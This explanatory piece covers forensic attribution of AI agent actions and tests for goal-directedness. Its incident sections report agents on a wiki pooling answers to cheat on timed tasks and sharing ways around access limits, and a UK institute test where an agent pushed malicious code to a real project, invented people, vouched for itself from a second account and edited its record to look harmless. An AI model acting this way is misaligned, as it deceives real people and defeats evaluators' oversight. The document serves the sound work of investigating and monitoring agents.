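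Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company, which sells software for collecting and searching logs, dealt with this problem after giving Cursor to hundreds of its developers. Cursor can run an outside program at set points, such as before a command or after a file edit. Elastic used this feature to record the time, user, machine, model, session, tool and command for each event. In about two months it collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines. An investigator who finds a suspicious command in the security log can look for a matching entry in the Cursor records.

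A match is good evidence that the agent issued the command, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that a person did. Elastic designed its script so that a failure would lose a log entry rather than delay the developer's work. Elastic also found that Cursor loaded the new settings only after a restart, so for a while machines that appeared to be covered recorded nothing. On machines that got the settings through the company's Cursor subscription, the log missed anyone using a personal login.

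Elastic chose not to record prompts, file contents or the model's responses, partly to reassure its developers, and Cursor does not give the script the model's reasoning. As a result, the log entry is the same whether an agent deletes a folder because the developer told it to or on its own initiative. The log can also mislead when it correctly identifies who ran a command. If a developer runs a faulty clean-up script by hand, for example, the agent may have written that script the day before.

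Giving each agent its own account would remove much of the confusion between the agent's changes and the developer's. But it wouldn't distinguish two runs that use the same agent account, so each run also needs its own identifier.

### Provenance graphs

A transcript lists calls in order but doesn't show which earlier results each call used. A provenance graph records these dependencies. It has one kind of node for tool calls and another for data, such as files and returned values. Arrows run from each call to the data it produced, and from data to the later calls that used it.

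Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, build such graphs from ordinary transcripts after a run has finished. Their program, AgentTrails, collects the strings that identify each result, such as a filename or a web address, and looks for them in later calls. It draws an arrow from a piece of data eⱼ, produced by call j, to a later call i if

K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(cᵢ) ≠ ∅ and j < i

K(eⱼ) is the set of strings that identify the data, and refs(cᵢ) is the set of strings that the arguments of call i refer to. The formula means that the two sets share at least one string and that call j came before call i.

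On the build server, line 2 returned a list of folders that included the audit folder. If line 3 named that folder, the graph would have an arrow from the list to the deletion, which would be good evidence that the agent chose to delete the folder rather than reaching it through a link. But if the name was among the 194 that the transcript dropped, there would be no arrow, and the graph would look the same as if the agent had never listed the folder.

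Some dependencies leave no exact match, for example when an agent reads a number in one result and uses it in a later calculation. AgentTrails treats shared values and search terms as possible links. A language model then suggests corrections to the graph, and the program accepts only those that fit the order of the calls and the graph's format. Exact matches, possible links and the model's corrections stay distinguishable, so an investigator can ignore the arrows that depend on a language model's judgement. Even an exact match shows only that the same string appears twice, because the agent could have taken a filename from its instructions instead of the earlier result.

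Wu and colleagues demonstrated AgentTrails on two scientific tasks. In the first, an agent calculated a property of a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The graph showed that the agent computed one constant from several separate quantities, then used it in two more calculations before reaching its answer. The order of the calls alone did not show this structure. In the second, they compared three runs of a gene-analysis agent by merging similar steps from the different runs into one graph. The highest-scoring run followed a fairly direct path through the graph, while the other two made extra calls away from that path.

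Neither demonstration involved tracing damage to its cause, and neither measured how often the arrows were right. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct dependencies by hand in 10 transcripts to test the arrows' accuracy, but they call the first results promising without giving figures. They also haven't assessed how well the program works on very long transcripts or large collections of transcripts. For now, an investigator can use a graph like this to decide which calls to examine, but should check any important arrow against the original records.

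### Eighteen thousand posts and no chain of thought

In the summer of 2026, outside researchers had to attribute a change without access to the agents' transcripts or the machines they ran on. They had found a German-language programming wiki full of posts by AI agents. People had edited the site about 20 times in the previous decade. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Byrd, Kitts and colleagues (2026) counted about 18,000 posts, most of them on this wiki, and rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history. TechSpot gives a lower count for the data they published, with 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages under 3,103 agent names between 11 May and 2 July.

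About half of the editors' names seemed to refer to OpenAI, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relays reporting by Reuters. But anyone can call themselves "OpenAIResearcher", so the researchers also looked at where the traffic came from. They traced 98.5% of about 17,000 edits to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI and many other companies use. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received requests from addresses that OpenAI lists for the tool its models use to fetch web pages.

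This tied the posts to OpenAI's models, but a customer running those models on Azure might have left the same traces. The researchers thought this unlikely, because running thousands of agents for six weeks would be expensive and OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked some of what the agents tried. They also noticed that visitors from addresses registered to OpenAI began reading the pages on 21 June, and that the agents almost completely stopped posting the next day. They concluded that OpenAI had probably intervened. The timing is consistent with that, but it doesn't prove that the visitors had anything to do with the agents stopping.

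The pieces of evidence are much stronger together than any one is alone. The day after the report came out, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). This establishes which company's agents were involved, but it doesn't link any particular post to a particular run. An agent may have used several names or shared one with other agents.

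The researchers inferred the agents' purpose from what the agents wrote. The agents seemed to be working on timed sets of questions, usually five in a row, that required looking things up online. They had plenty of time for the first question but in some cases only about a minute for each later one, so it helped to know the later questions in advance. Many agents had received questions that others had already answered. They asked one another for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around the limits on their internet access. When an administrator started deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page with a name starting with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer.

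Cheating on the task explains all of this well. The posts are also better evidence of purpose than an explanation an agent gives when questioned later, because the agents were using the posts to get the work done. But the posts show only what the agents told each other. Von Arx and her colleagues could not tell whether the task was part of training or a test. They expected the agents' chains of thought, which OpenAI holds, to provide much more evidence about motives and strategy.

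The posts about getting around restrictions suggest that at least some agents knew the restrictions existed. They don't show whether every agent that copied an answer knew its developer didn't want it to. Outlook Business reports that Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, described the behaviour as a hacking attempt and that OpenAI disputed this.

Other volunteers then used the agents' odd names and repeated phrases to search for more posts. By 10 September, members of one group believed they had found agent activity on at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the new finds were small, nobody had independently confirmed many of them, and the volunteers couldn't link most of the sites to any company. Similar wording may suggest that an agent wrote a post, but it is weak evidence of who was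 running the agent.

### How the UK institute counted 19 actions

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and traced it to an agent that had tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. The agents were AISI's own, so it had the transcripts of all 122 runs. Over the following days, it searched them with automated tools and had experts examine them by hand.

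AISI counted distinct actions that went beyond the scope of the test. Using the internet did not count by itself, because AISI had deliberately let the agents go online to download tools. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the authorised target was the simulated network, so acting against a real person or organisation was out of scope, as was using real outside accounts or services. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and the other 2 came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

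AISI stresses that these 19 actions were not separate incidents. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. Counting efforts instead of actions would give a much smaller total. The number of affected runs depends less on how the actions are grouped. If one of the ten affected runs belongs to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other nine belong to Mythos 5, so the behavior occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs.

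Even these figures don't give a reliable rate for each model, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used those accounts. An investigator who treated each account as one agent would therefore have assigned some actions to the wrong run.

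The public pages were misleading in other ways. After someone challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report in which one account vouches for another's code as if it were an independent reviewer. The same agent controlled both accounts, and a summary of its reasoning shows that it delayed the second comment to make the two seem unconnected.

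"Unsanctioned" means that AISI did not intend to allow the actions, and the agents may not have known where the limits were. AISI says it did not specifically tell them to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. But according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, OpenAI said the test prompt had prohibited its model's two actions. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without the prompt. If OpenAI is right, its model ignored or misread an instruction, but if AISI's description also applies to that run, the model had less reason to think the actions were forbidden.

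AISI also found that a mistake in the prompt had led agents in some runs to believe they could not solve the challenge within its intended limits. Other agents went beyond the limits even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. In the most serious case, the agent seems to have wrongly believed that the open-source project was connected with the challenge. AISI isn't certain when, or to what extent, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Its extensive efforts to deceive them show that it wanted the code accepted, but not whether it thought they were part of the test. AISI plans to have METR review the incident independently.

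### What has to be kept

For the engineer to trace the audit folder, several records have to survive and share enough identifiers for her to connect them:

| Record | What it lets her establish | What she loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete tool calls and results, numbered by run and call | What the agent asked for and what it saw | She can't tell whether the 194 missing names included the audit folder |
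| Links between each run and its sub-agents | Which agent gave the instruction | A parent agent's order can look like a user's |
| System log with process numbers, start times and parent processes | Which process made the change | She has to guess from timing |
| Separate accounts or credentials for each agent | Whether a person or an agent acted | The agent looks like the developer |
| Snapshots from before and after | What changed, including effects that no call mentions | She may never notice some of the damage |
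| Edit history of scheduled jobs and shared files | Whether an earlier call set up a later change | The trail ends at the scheduler |

Evaluations of agents that can go online also need network records. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends that evaluations keep enough network data and transcripts for staff to notice promptly when an agent leaves its permitted area. AISI's security team noticed the traffic from its test machine only through general monitoring, three days after the unsanctioned actions began. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring of each test.

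The records also have to be kept until somebody notices the problem. In the clean-up list case, the relevant tool call was three days old, so a log kept for 24 hours would no longer have contained it. Repeating the agent's decisions also requires other records, including the exact text that the model received.

If an agent can write to its own records, they are weaker evidence even if it never changes them, because it could have deleted entries for calls it made or added entries for events that never happened. Investigators of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion had to deal with falsified transcripts. Ordinary logging systems can also allow tampering. Elastic notes that on Apple computers the user can change the local log until the company's software has copied it elsewhere. An agent running under that user's account would normally have the same permission.

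The simplest way to protect a log is to copy each entry immediately to another machine, where the agent can't change or delete it. A gap in the copies is then a warning sign, especially if the agent's machine was busy at the time. Copying doesn't help if the original entry was false, so the investigator also needs a record from a source the agent doesn't control, such as the operating system or the service the agent contacted.

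## Testing whether a process acts toward a goal

Suppose the process numbers show that the agent's own command deleted the old builds. The scheduled job also deletes folders, but it isn't acting toward a goal, since it works through its list whether the disk is full or empty. The agent may have been following a routine too, or it may have chosen the deletion for its effects. Researchers have proposed several ways to distinguish these two cases without first determining which goal the agent had.

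### The intentional stance

Most of these tests go back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked how an observer can best predict what a system will do. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts the system's behavior from what it is made of and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever would serve those desires if those beliefs were true.

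*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone follows a parabola, and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the path has that shape. The intentional stance suits a program that plays Go well, even if the program is only a fixed network that turns each board position into a move. Listing the network's weights would take volumes, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat falls in between, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature".

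On Dennett's view, an observer may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. This suits language model agents because the observer doesn't need a theory of what happens inside them. But stated this loosely, the view attributes goals to too many systems. Anyone can invent a desire after the fact that matches what a system did, such as a thrown stone's desire to follow a parabola.

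### Adapting to changed effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm sets its price to make a profit. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably choose another price. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it won't adapt if someone widens the pipe. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition under the name "functional agency", which concerns how a system behaves and not whether it has experiences.

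The formal version uses a causal graph with two layers. Ordinary variables record events, such as which way a mouse steps. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how the event depends on its causes. The mouse's decision rule is the mechanism behind its step.

In the main example, the mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can step left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The best step depends on both mechanisms:

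| Chance of landing on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it steps right | Success if it steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the changes should step left in the middle two rows and right in the others. In the graph, this appears as arrows from the mechanisms of later events to the mouse's decision rule, which the rock lacks. The mouse needs a chance to learn, so Kenton and colleagues imagine it in the same maze many times. A change that lasts through every trial can alter its rule, but a change to one trial after the mouse has settled on a rule comes too late to do so.

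An experimenter can discover the graph in three steps:

1. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, change the first and see whether the second responds. If it responds under any setting of the others, draw an arrow. Do this for every pair, in both directions.
2. For each arrow from one mechanism to another, cut the first variable off from everything it affects directly. Check whether the second mechanism still responds.
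3. Restore those links and cut the second variable off from its own effects instead. Check whether the response disappears.

Step 2 distinguishes the mouse's response to the cheese's location from its response to the ice. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the floor is, so the ice mattered only as a means. The mouse still responds to the cheese's location, because nothing in the graph depends on getting the cheese. In step 3, the mouse's movements no longer have any effect, so it should stop adjusting them to where the cheese is. An arrow that passes both checks is called terminal. It runs from something an agent values for its own sake, called a utility, to a decision the agent makes. The experimenter then assigns decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows to the same agent.

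Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram of decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent and contains at least one of each.
- After any intervention, every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation, given what the other agents do.
- An agent with several equally good rules always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
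- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows leading into them.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way she likes.

Language model agents don't meet these standards. They make poor choices, and they may choose differently when nothing has changed. But the experimenter can still find a decision under weaker conditions, at the risk of some false positives. Her graph has to include something the agent cares about, or a step toward it, and the agent has to care enough that this shapes its behaviour. She also has to be able to change which choice is best, in a way the agent can discover.

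### Changing what a delete command does

The engineer can try a rough version of this test on copies of the build server. She gives the agent two commands for dealing with old builds and changes what they accomplish:

| Copy of the server | "Delete" | "Archive" | Best command for freeing space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Removes the builds | Moves them to another folder on the same disk | Delete |
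| Swapped | Moves them to another folder on the same disk | Moves them to another machine | Archive |
| Refilled | As in one of the copies above, but another program immediately uses any freed space | As in the same copy | Neither |
| Inert | Leaves the builds where they are | Leaves the builds where they are | Neither |

Both commands always return "Finished, no errors", because many programs try something else after an error, and an agent could have learned to do this without pursuing a goal. To notice the swap, the agent has to measure the disk again, as it did in line 4 of the invented log, and see that the disk is still nearly full. If it then runs "archive", it is responding to what its first command accomplished.

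The refilled copy corresponds to step 2. If the agent keeps choosing whichever command gets the builds off the disk, even after seeing that this frees no space, it may want the builds gone for some other reason. The inert copy corresponds to step 3. Once the agent has learned that neither command does anything, its choice between them shouldn't depend on how full the disk is. If it does, something other than the commands' effects is driving the choice, perhaps the number in the disk report.

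The tester needs several runs of each copy because the model's choices vary. Suppose the agent chooses "archive" in 1 of 10 ordinary runs and 9 of 10 swapped runs. If those 10 "archive" runs were distributed at random among the 20, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 900 tries.

Whether a system counts as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test can depend on whether it adapts during training or during a run. In training, an algorithm adjusts a model's weights over many episodes. Kenton and colleagues count that training process as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy generally fails their test because it no longer changes. A strict reading of the test would therefore exclude the agent on the build server, whose weights stay fixed throughout the run.

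Kenton and colleagues' treatment of a simpler learner, the bandit algorithm, suggests how to apply the test within a run. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options, such as slot machines, and learns from the payouts which one to favour. Its second choice depends on the first payout, even though its code never changes. When Kenton and colleagues combine the rounds into a single graph, their procedure identifies the choice as a decision and the payout as a utility. A language model in a loop is similar, because its later calls can depend on the results of its earlier ones.

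This is why feedback from tools makes agency easier to detect. A model that writes a single answer gets no feedback on the effects of its answer. To test it, an experimenter would have to retrain it or describe the changed effects in the prompt, and the description might alter its behaviour for other reasons, as may have happened when GPT-4 refused to translate the explosives instructions. With tools, the experimenter can leave the instructions unchanged and change only what the commands do. The agent receives the changed results and can respond in the same run. A chatbot may be just as goal-directed, but this test won't detect it.

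A negative result is harder to interpret. An agent will keep using "delete" in the swapped copy if it never rechecks the disk, or if it checks and misreads the number. Before concluding that the agent was following a routine, the engineer should confirm from the transcript that the agent received the evidence of the swap.

### Comparing agents with devices

Sometimes the engineer has only a record of what a process did. Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation for such a record. A device, in their terms, maps inputs directly to outputs, following rules such as "when there is a wall ahead, turn". An agent chooses actions that serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the process is an agent:

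P(agent | actions) = P(agent) × P(actions | agent) / [P(agent) × P(actions | agent) + P(device) × P(actions | device)]

P(actions | agent) is a weighted average over possible goals, and P(actions | device) is a weighted average over possible input-output rules. One version of the method gives more weight to rules with shorter descriptions.

Suppose the engineer starts with a 10% probability that a process is an agent, and then observes five calls. Given the calls before it, each call has a probability of 0.5 under the agent model and 0.2 under the device model. The result is

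0.1 × 0.5⁵ / (0.1 × 0.5⁵ + 0.9 × 0.2⁵) = 0.003125 / (0.003125 + 0.000288) ≈ 0.92

Each call multiplies the odds by 2.5. After three calls the probability is 0.63, and after five it is 0.92. If she had started at 0.5, as Orseau and colleagues do, the probability after five calls would be 0.99.

The answer depends heavily on the device model. A model of a script for cleaning build servers might give each of the same calls a probability of 0.4, and the result would be only 0.25. When a process is stuck in a loop, like the research agent that kept repeating a faulty search, the rule "repeat the last call" predicts every call after the first almost perfectly. A long record therefore does not by itself make the agent explanation more likely.

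Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moved through a small maze containing four coloured balloons. The agent model allowed four goals, one for each balloon. The device model covered rules based on the last move and the square ahead. There are more than 200 trillion such rules, even without allowing for errors. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. The method still classed it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a simple rule would have had trouble getting there at all.

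In another trial, the triangle started toward one balloon and then changed course for a different one. The device model explained this better than an agent model with a single fixed goal. When the researchers let the goal change occasionally, the agent model explained the movement much better than the device model. Similarly, if an agent on the build server interrupts its clean-up to repair a broken script, the engineer could mistake it for a device by using a model that allows only one goal.

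Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what the system actually did. The rock in the pipe always blocks it, so the method could wrongly classify the rock as an agent. They also point out that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, a direct description is already so short that mentioning a goal can't make it shorter.

### Measuring the degree of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in predicting a system's choices that comes from supposing that it pursues a particular goal, compared with guessing at random. For a policy π and a utility U, it is

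MEG(π, U) = max over m in M(U) of E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log (1/n) ) ]

Here d is a choice, s is the information available when the system makes it, and n is the number of options. The sum covers all the choices, and E is the average over what the policy π does. Each m is a model of how something that pursues U might behave. For each level of success, from the worst possible to the best, the set M(U) contains the most random (highest-entropy) policy that achieves it. Using the most random policy keeps other assumptions out of the model.

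Suppose an agent has four commands to choose from. It picks the one that frees the most space 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Let U be 1 for the best command and 0 for the rest. The most random policy that picks the best command 70% of the time divides the remaining 30% equally, so it matches the agent exactly. Using logarithms to base 2, its average score is

0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −1.36

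A random guess scores log₂ ¼ = −2, so MEG is about 0.64 bits. An agent that always chose the best command would have an MEG of 2 bits, the maximum, and one that chose at random would have an MEG of 0. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which would give 0.45 out of a maximum of 1.39.

By this measure, a system that reliably avoids a goal can score as high as one that reliably reaches it, because neither pattern is likely to happen by chance. For example, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as goal-directed as one that always finds it.

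The difficulty of the task also affects the score. MacDermott and colleagues tested programs that had to cross a grid to a goal square without falling off a cliff. As the programs' moves became more random, the scores fell toward zero. Scores for the intended goal also fell when the researchers enlarged the goal area, because more ways of moving now led to success. This happened even though the programs still played as well as possible. If almost any clean-up command would have freed enough space on the build server, the engineer can learn little from the agent's success about whether it was trying to free space.

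Another result helps when an agent's ultimate goal lies far in the future. Suppose the agent's calls can affect tomorrow's build only through the state of the disk tonight. If the engineer considers every possible preference about the disk and every possible preference about the build, the agent's score for the disk will be at least as high as its score for the build. She can therefore look for signs of a goal in the disk tonight without waiting for the build.

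### When a log can't decide

Nobody can calculate MEG from observations alone. The experimenter has to be able to run other policies in the same environment and see what they achieve. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) shows with small simulated environments that the need for experiments extends beyond MEG.

In one example, a red program and a blue program step left or right at the same moment. One leads by choosing a direction at random, and the other usually copies it. Because they move simultaneously, "blue leads" and "red leads" fit the observations equally well, and each stays at 50% probability however long the analyst watches. The analyst can get evidence, though not proof, by forcing red to step left once. The probability that blue leads then rises to 82% if blue steps right and falls to 36% if blue steps left.

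In another environment, two programs look for a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze, and both ordinarily find it about 99% of the time. One trained in mazes where the type of floor always indicated where the reward was. When the analysts moved the reward without changing the floor, this program reached it only about half the time. The other had trained with every combination of floor and reward location, and it still reached the reward more than 99% of the time. An observer who saw the programs only under ordinary conditions would have said that both were pursuing the reward.

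The clean-up routine resembles a third case, in which a program sometimes needs a key to open a door. Two programs almost always picked up the key when the door was closed, and both nearly always reached the reward. When the door was already open, one took the key about half the time and the other took it 99.6% of the time. The second program fetched the key whether or not it was useful, even though fetching a key looks purposeful. The engineer could likewise give the agent a server with an empty disk and see whether it still deletes the old builds. Investigators use the same reasoning when they re-run real incidents.

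An analyst who has only logs may still find evidence. Tools sometimes malfunction, and a run in which the delete command silently did nothing is close to the swapped-command experiment, although that run may have been unusual in other ways. Records of similar agents can also help. In one of the simulations, an analyst knew that some programs preferred red rewards and others green. After seeing an unknown program take a red reward behind one door, the analyst could infer with 99% probability that it would have taken the red one behind the other door. Déletang and colleagues warn that such claims aren't meaningful without a suitable comparison group.

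### Thermostats, scripts and the choice of variables

A common objection to tests like these is that a thermostat passes them. It gets the maximum MEG score if it always turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The maximum is 1 bit per decision, or 1,000 bits over a thousand readings, so a high total doesn't indicate sophistication. The thermostat is a borderline case in Orseau and colleagues' comparison. It fails the definition in *Discovering Agents* because, if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps it running while the room gets colder.

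One reply is to accept that thermostats are goal-directed in a very weak sense and ask how many kinds of change a process can adapt to. A thermostat adapts to changes in temperature. An agent that works around a swapped command, then a full archive, then a disk report in an unfamiliar format is harder to describe as a device, because the description needs another rule for each new change.

A fixed script may carry out its author's goal even if the script itself fails the test. The scheduled clean-up job fails the test in *Discovering Agents* because it would keep deleting even if deletion stopped freeing space. But its author probably wrote it to free space and would have written it differently if deletion had worked differently. Kenton and colleagues respond by including the process that created the system, so the script and its author together count as an agent, though the script alone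 does not. If the job fails the test, the engineer should therefore examine the goal of whoever wrote its list.

The same reply applies to training. If training rewarded a model for deleting old files, the model might delete them out of habit, even in a run where deletion achieved nothing. The model would look like a device during that run, although the training process had adapted to the reward. The developer would then need to change the training, because telling the model that deletion doesn't help might make no difference.

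A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on which variables the investigator includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. With all three included, the blueprint is the decision variable and the correctness of the readings is the utility variable. The thermometer becomes the decision variable if the blueprint is left out, or the utility variable if the correctness of the readings is left out instead. Kenton and colleagues consider each description reasonable from its own point of view, but an investigator who omits a variable may look for the agent in the wrong place.

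A MEG score can be meaningless if the investigator chooses the wrong variables. If she allows any utility over the system's own actions, every policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes. For an agent with tools, the investigator can use effects outside the model, such as free space on the disk. If she leaves out the effect that the agent acts toward, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating the score as the evidence that the chosen variables provide, so a low score doesn't show that the agent has no goal.

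In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no choice of variables would make the measurement objective. They hold that a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. If the maze contains no cheese, nobody can distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one that is wandering. Even when the mouse reaches some cheese, it may have wanted that piece, any cheese or just food. They also doubt that the methods can handle several interacting agents, because each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, which quickly makes the calculations unmanageable.

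Some of these problems have partial solutions. An experimenter can put cheese in the maze. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first measures what a system can do and then how fully it uses those abilities on a task. Under this method, an agent that didn't know how to use the archive command would not appear unwilling to free space. The problem of several agents remains. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure treats two agents with the same utility as one, so a parent agent and its sub-agents could appear as a single agent. That may be acceptable if the engineer wants to know whether the group was pursuing a goal, but she can't use the result to determine which agent made the decision.

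Orseau and colleagues largely agree that the results depend on the observer, since they call their probability subjective. But the engineer needs to know whether this process will change its tool calls when the effects of those calls change, which doesn't require a single correct list of agents in the world. Two investigators who agree on the variables and the interventions can run the same experiment and compare their results.

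## Inferring which goal a sequence of actions serves

An agent that switches to "archive" once "delete" stops working is probably acting toward a goal. It may be trying to free space, remove old builds from the disk, or just lower the reported disk usage. Goal inference means working back from the agent's actions to the goal that best explains them. The usual method is to assume a goal, predict what a fairly sensible agent with that goal would do, and compare the prediction with the log of the agent's actions.

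### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, or finished an errand that nobody noticed, such as posting a letter. Or she may just be acting erratically. Baker and colleagues propose that people choose between such explanations by running planning backwards. For each possible goal, the observer predicts what someone with that goal would do, then favours the goals that predicted what happened:

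P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

This is Bayes' rule again, applied to goals. P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before seeing the actions. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted this way. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer still has to divide each goal's product by the sum of the products for all goals.

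To get the likelihood, the observer needs a theory of how agents choose. In Baker and colleagues' mazes, every step has a small cost until the agent reaches its goal, so a rational agent takes the shortest route. Real agents sometimes don't, so the model chooses by the softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely but not certain:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′, g))

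Here, s is the situation, a is an action and g is the goal. Q is how well an agent with goal g can expect to do if it takes action a now and acts sensibly afterwards. The sum covers every available action a′. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and when β is large, it almost always picks the best action.

In the earlier example, an agent chooses between a four-call route that deletes the audit folder and a one-call route that leaves it intact. Under the same scoring, an agent that wants the records gone scores 6 for deleting the folder and −1 for leaving it, while an agent that doesn't care scores −4 and −1. The engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent wants the records gone, and then sees it take the deleting route.

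| β | Chance of the deleting route if it wants the records gone | Chance of the deleting route if it doesn't care | Updated probability that it wants them gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.047 | 0.53 |
| 3 | Almost 1 | 0.0001 | Above 0.99 |

Depending on β, the same choice can be almost no evidence of the agent's goal or close to proof of it. The engineer should therefore estimate β from the agent's ordinary work, for example by counting how often it makes needless tool calls on harmless tasks.

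Even with a good estimate of β, the softmax rule allows only for random mistakes. An agent that doesn't know the shorter route exists will take the longer one every time, but the rule treats each repetition as an independent choice. With β at 1, seeing the deleting route on two nights would raise the 5% to 96%. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that repeated errors mislead methods that assume random ones.

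False beliefs cause a similar problem. The version of inverse planning that Baker and colleagues tested assumes that the agent sees its surroundings completely and correctly. If an agent deleted an audit folder because it mistook the folder for a cache, the method would conclude that it wanted to delete an audit folder. Baker and colleagues also sketch a fuller version, in which the agent's beliefs depend on what it has been able to see. An investigator can recover some of what a language model agent has seen from the tool results, which show what the agent had a chance to read.

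To test their theory, Baker and colleagues showed people animations of a figure moving through a maze and asked them to infer its goal, either during the movement or afterwards, or to predict what it would do next. They then compared the answers with those of several models, including ones in which the goal could change or include a stop along the way. The results support the idea that people infer goals roughly by inverse planning, at least in mazes. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, inverse planning can also closely match how people infer one another's beliefs, preferences and habits. But people may misread a language model agent's goals, and a model that matches their judgements would then make the same mistakes.

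### The permission change

Suppose the engineer has confirmed from the system log that the agent's own command deleted the audit folder. To keep the calculation simple, she assumes that exactly one of three explanations is true: the agent deleted the folder as a side effect of clearing space, it mistook the folder for a cache, or it deliberately deleted the records. Before looking further, she gives these explanations probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

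She then finds that, shortly before the deletion, the agent changed the permissions on the audit folder so that it could delete it. A general clean-up would rarely include such a step, so she gives it a probability of 0.02 if the loss was a side effect. An agent that took the folder for a cache might have run into a refusal and treated it as a technical fault, which she puts at 0.10. An agent that wanted the records gone would often have needed the change, so she puts that at 0.60. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the same for real ones:

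| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the permission change | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.20 |
| Mistake | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.36 |
| Deliberate | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.43 |

The posterior is the probability after accounting for the new evidence. Deliberate deletion was the least likely explanation and is now the most likely, though it is still less likely than the other two combined.

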